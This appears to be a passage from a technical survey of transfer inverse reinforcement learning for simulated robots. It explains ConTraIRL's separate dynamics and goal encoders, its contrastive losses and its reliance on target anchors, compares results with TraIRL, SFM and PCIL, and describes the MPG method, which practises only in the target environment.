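A stronger test would use a target environment where the candidate rewards favour different behaviour. For example, a reward learned only from speed would do poorly for a robot carrying a heavy load, which has to trade speed against effort. A reward with the wrong ratio of grass to road would also do poorly on a map where that ratio changes the best route. In the source environments, TraIRL's policies reached 87 and 79 per cent of the half-cheetah experts' scores, so its reward did not fully explain even the demonstrations it was trained on.

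### Separate encoders for bodies and goals

TraIRL uses one description of the state for everything that varies. *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) considers demonstrations that differ in both dynamics and goal. Each source environment has a dynamics label d, such as "front leg only", and a goal label g, such as "walk forward". The target combines a dynamics label and a goal label that each occur in the sources, but never together.

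In one of their half-cheetah targets, a robot with only its front leg working has to walk forward. The sources include the same robot running forward, running backward and walking backward. They also include forward walking by robots with only the back leg working and robots with both legs working.

ConTraIRL trains two encoders. The dynamics encoder Φ_d(s,d) should give similar outputs for all experts with the same body, whatever their goals. The goal encoder Φ_g(s,g) should do the same for experts with the same goal, whatever their bodies. Both compare states only within a phase, one of 20 stages of the behaviour such as standing up or running. The program averages the experts' outputs for each body and phase ψ to get z_d(ψ), and for each goal and phase to get z_g(ψ). The reward is the sum of two similarities,

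r(s,d,g,ψ) = Φ_d(s,d)·z_d(ψ) + Φ_g(s,g)·z_g(ψ).

The encoders' outputs have length at most 1, so each similarity lies between −1 and 1. In the half-cheetah example, z_d comes from the three sources with a working front leg, and z_g comes from the two sources that walk forward.

Two losses train the encoders. One uses pairs of expert states. If the two states share the relevant label and the phase, the loss is 1 − z_i·z_j, which pulls their embeddings together. Otherwise it is max(0, z_i·z_j − ε), which pushes the embeddings apart until their similarity falls to a small margin ε. So the dynamics encoder should give matching embeddings to a front-leg robot running forward and another running backward at the same phase, while the goal encoder should give them different ones.

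The other loss separates experts from learners. For two expert states with similarity e, and learner states whose similarities to the first expert state are l_1, …, l_N, it is

−log [ exp(e/τ) / ( exp(e/τ) + Σ_k exp(l_k/τ) ) ],

with τ = 0.07. With one learner state and e = 0.9, the loss is 0.69 if the learner looks just like the expert (l = 0.9) and 0.003 if l = 0.5. The encoders lower this loss by making learners look different from experts, and the policies then practise with the reward to look more like them.

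Gui and colleagues prove that a simplified form of this loss makes the policy match the experts' distribution of states for each body and each goal. The simplified form replaces log(1 + exp(x)) with log 2 + x/2, where x = (l − e)/τ, which is accurate only when x is close to zero. In the example with l = 0.5, x is −5.7, and the simplified loss is −2.2 while the original is 0.003. The proof therefore applies well to the original loss only while learners and experts are hard to tell apart.

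### What ConTraIRL has to be given

ConTraIRL needs a body label and a goal label for every environment. The reward depends on the body label, so it can differ between bodies, as in MH-AIRL. Its dynamics term measures how much the agent looks like an expert with that body, which is closer to imitation than to a preference. A robot with a new fault has no average z_d, so ConTraIRL cannot compute a reward for it. The method is designed for new combinations of familiar bodies and goals, not unseen dynamics.

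Body labels are easier to get than phase labels. Gui and colleagues recovered the body labels from the recorded joint positions with 95.6 per cent accuracy, given the list of possible bodies and a simulator for each. For phase labels, someone has to write rules in advance for each environment, using quantities such as speed, joint positions and elapsed time. These rules may supply some of the guidance that should come from the reward. Under the theory, the agent matches the experts' states within each phase but not the time spent in each phase, so an agent that stood still for ever, exactly as experts stand at the start, would match the first phase perfectly. Rules that include elapsed time presumably prevent this.

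The method also trains the encoders and the target policy together, with practice in the target environment throughout, so its scores don't come from the standard transfer test.

The last requirement is a set of expert states from the target, called anchors. By default, these are 20 per cent of the states in one expert trajectory, with their phase labels. The next table shows the half-cheetah's scores in the target environments with fewer anchors, as a fraction of the expert's score. All the methods had the same demonstrations, labels and anchors. SFM matches the expert's expected future features, and PCIL uses a single encoder and a contrastive loss like ConTraIRL's.

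| Share of states from one target trajectory | TraIRL | SFM | PCIL | ConTraIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| 5% | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| None | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

ConTraIRL reaches 4 per cent of the expert's score when it trains on complete expert trajectories from nine source environments but sees no target states. A reward that captured what the demonstrators wanted would need no expert states from the target, so the high scores at the top of the table show that ConTraIRL makes good use of anchors. Gui and colleagues say that transfer without anchors is outside the scope of their work. They don't report a score for anchors alone, which would show how much the source demonstrations add.

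### Results on new combinations

With the default anchors, ConTraIRL scored 93 to 97 per cent of the expert's return on four simulated robots, compared with 88 to 92 per cent for PCIL and 88 to 90 per cent for SFM. The number of source environments ranged from 3 for the swimmer to 44 for the ant. A version of AIRL-ME that receives both labels scored 82 to 86 per cent, RIME 76 to 88 per cent and TraIRL 50 to 57 per cent. TraIRL had beaten AIRL-ME and RIME in the 2025 experiments, but in those experiments all of a robot's demonstrators had the same goal.

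When Gui and colleagues fixed the goal and changed only the dynamics, TraIRL scored 96 to 98 per cent and ConTraIRL 97 per cent. So the second encoder brought no improvement when all the demonstrators shared one reward. When the goals also varied, replacing the two encoders with one cut ConTraIRL's score from 0.93 to 0.27 on the ant and from 0.95 to 0.59 on the half-cheetah.

The encoders do not separate the two factors completely. A small classifier given only the dynamics encoder's output predicted the goal correctly 44 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. Given the goal encoder's output, it predicted the dynamics correctly 35 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. The goal encoder's output, which should describe only the goal, therefore still contains some information about the body.

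In a harder test, the care robot had to feed a person, give them a drink or scratch an itch, with a pillar in one of ten places around it. ConTraIRL completed 62 per cent of the new combinations of task and pillar position, compared with 31 per cent for SFM and 4 per cent for TraIRL.

Related methods learn other things that experts share. Gui and colleagues describe XIRL, from 2022, which learns a representation of task progress that is the same for different bodies and rewards the agent for getting closer to the goal in that representation. They also mention CoMI-IRL, from 2026, which uses contrastive learning to sort demonstrations by intention.

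### Practising only in the target environment

AIRL-ME, TraIRL and ConTraIRL all need a simulator for every source environment, because the learner has to practise in each one. But there may be recordings of a robot cleaning many rooms, for example, that nobody can rebuild in a simulator. *Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) therefore combines demonstrations of related tasks with practice in only the target environment.

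Their related tasks differ mainly in what the agent is meant to do. In the robot-arm experiments, for example, the target task may be opening a drawer, while the related tasks include closing a door and hammering. Each task has its own reward, and in the robot-arm experiments the dynamics also differ between tasks. Within a task, the starting positions of the arm and the objects vary. Because the tasks share no reward, the changes in dynamics can't narrow down the target's reward.

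Their method, MPG, adds two signals. A discriminator d(τ,s,a) receives a demonstration τ and estimates whether the action a in state s fits an expert at the same task. It trains on all the tasks, with actions from other tasks and from the current policy as counterexamples. A second network, p(s), estimates how many steps the agent is from the nearest expert state, in units of 0.001 per step. The reward is

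d(s,a) + 100 ( p(s) − p(s') ),

so the agent earns 0.1 for each step towards the expert's states.

The second part is almost a shaping term. If we ignore discounting and changes in p during training, it adds up over an episode to 100 times the difference between the starting and final distances. It helps an agent that has strayed find its way back, but it contains little information about what the task rewards.

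MPG used 2 to 25 demonstrations of each target task and 200 of each related task. It succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts on average over nine tasks. A policy trained to copy the expert, with a demonstration as an extra input, reached 41 per cent, GAIL 36 per cent and PEMIRL 11 per cent. PEMIRL had access to simulators for the related tasks but only a limited training budget. Without the related demonstrations, MPG did about as well as with the distance signal alone, so the discriminator's contribution comes mostly from the related tasks. In block stacking, using 4 related tasks instead of 2 helped, but using 8 instead of 4 did not.

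Liu and Zhang write that their reward can't train a new policy from scratch, because it develops together with the policy it trains. That rules out the standard transfer test.
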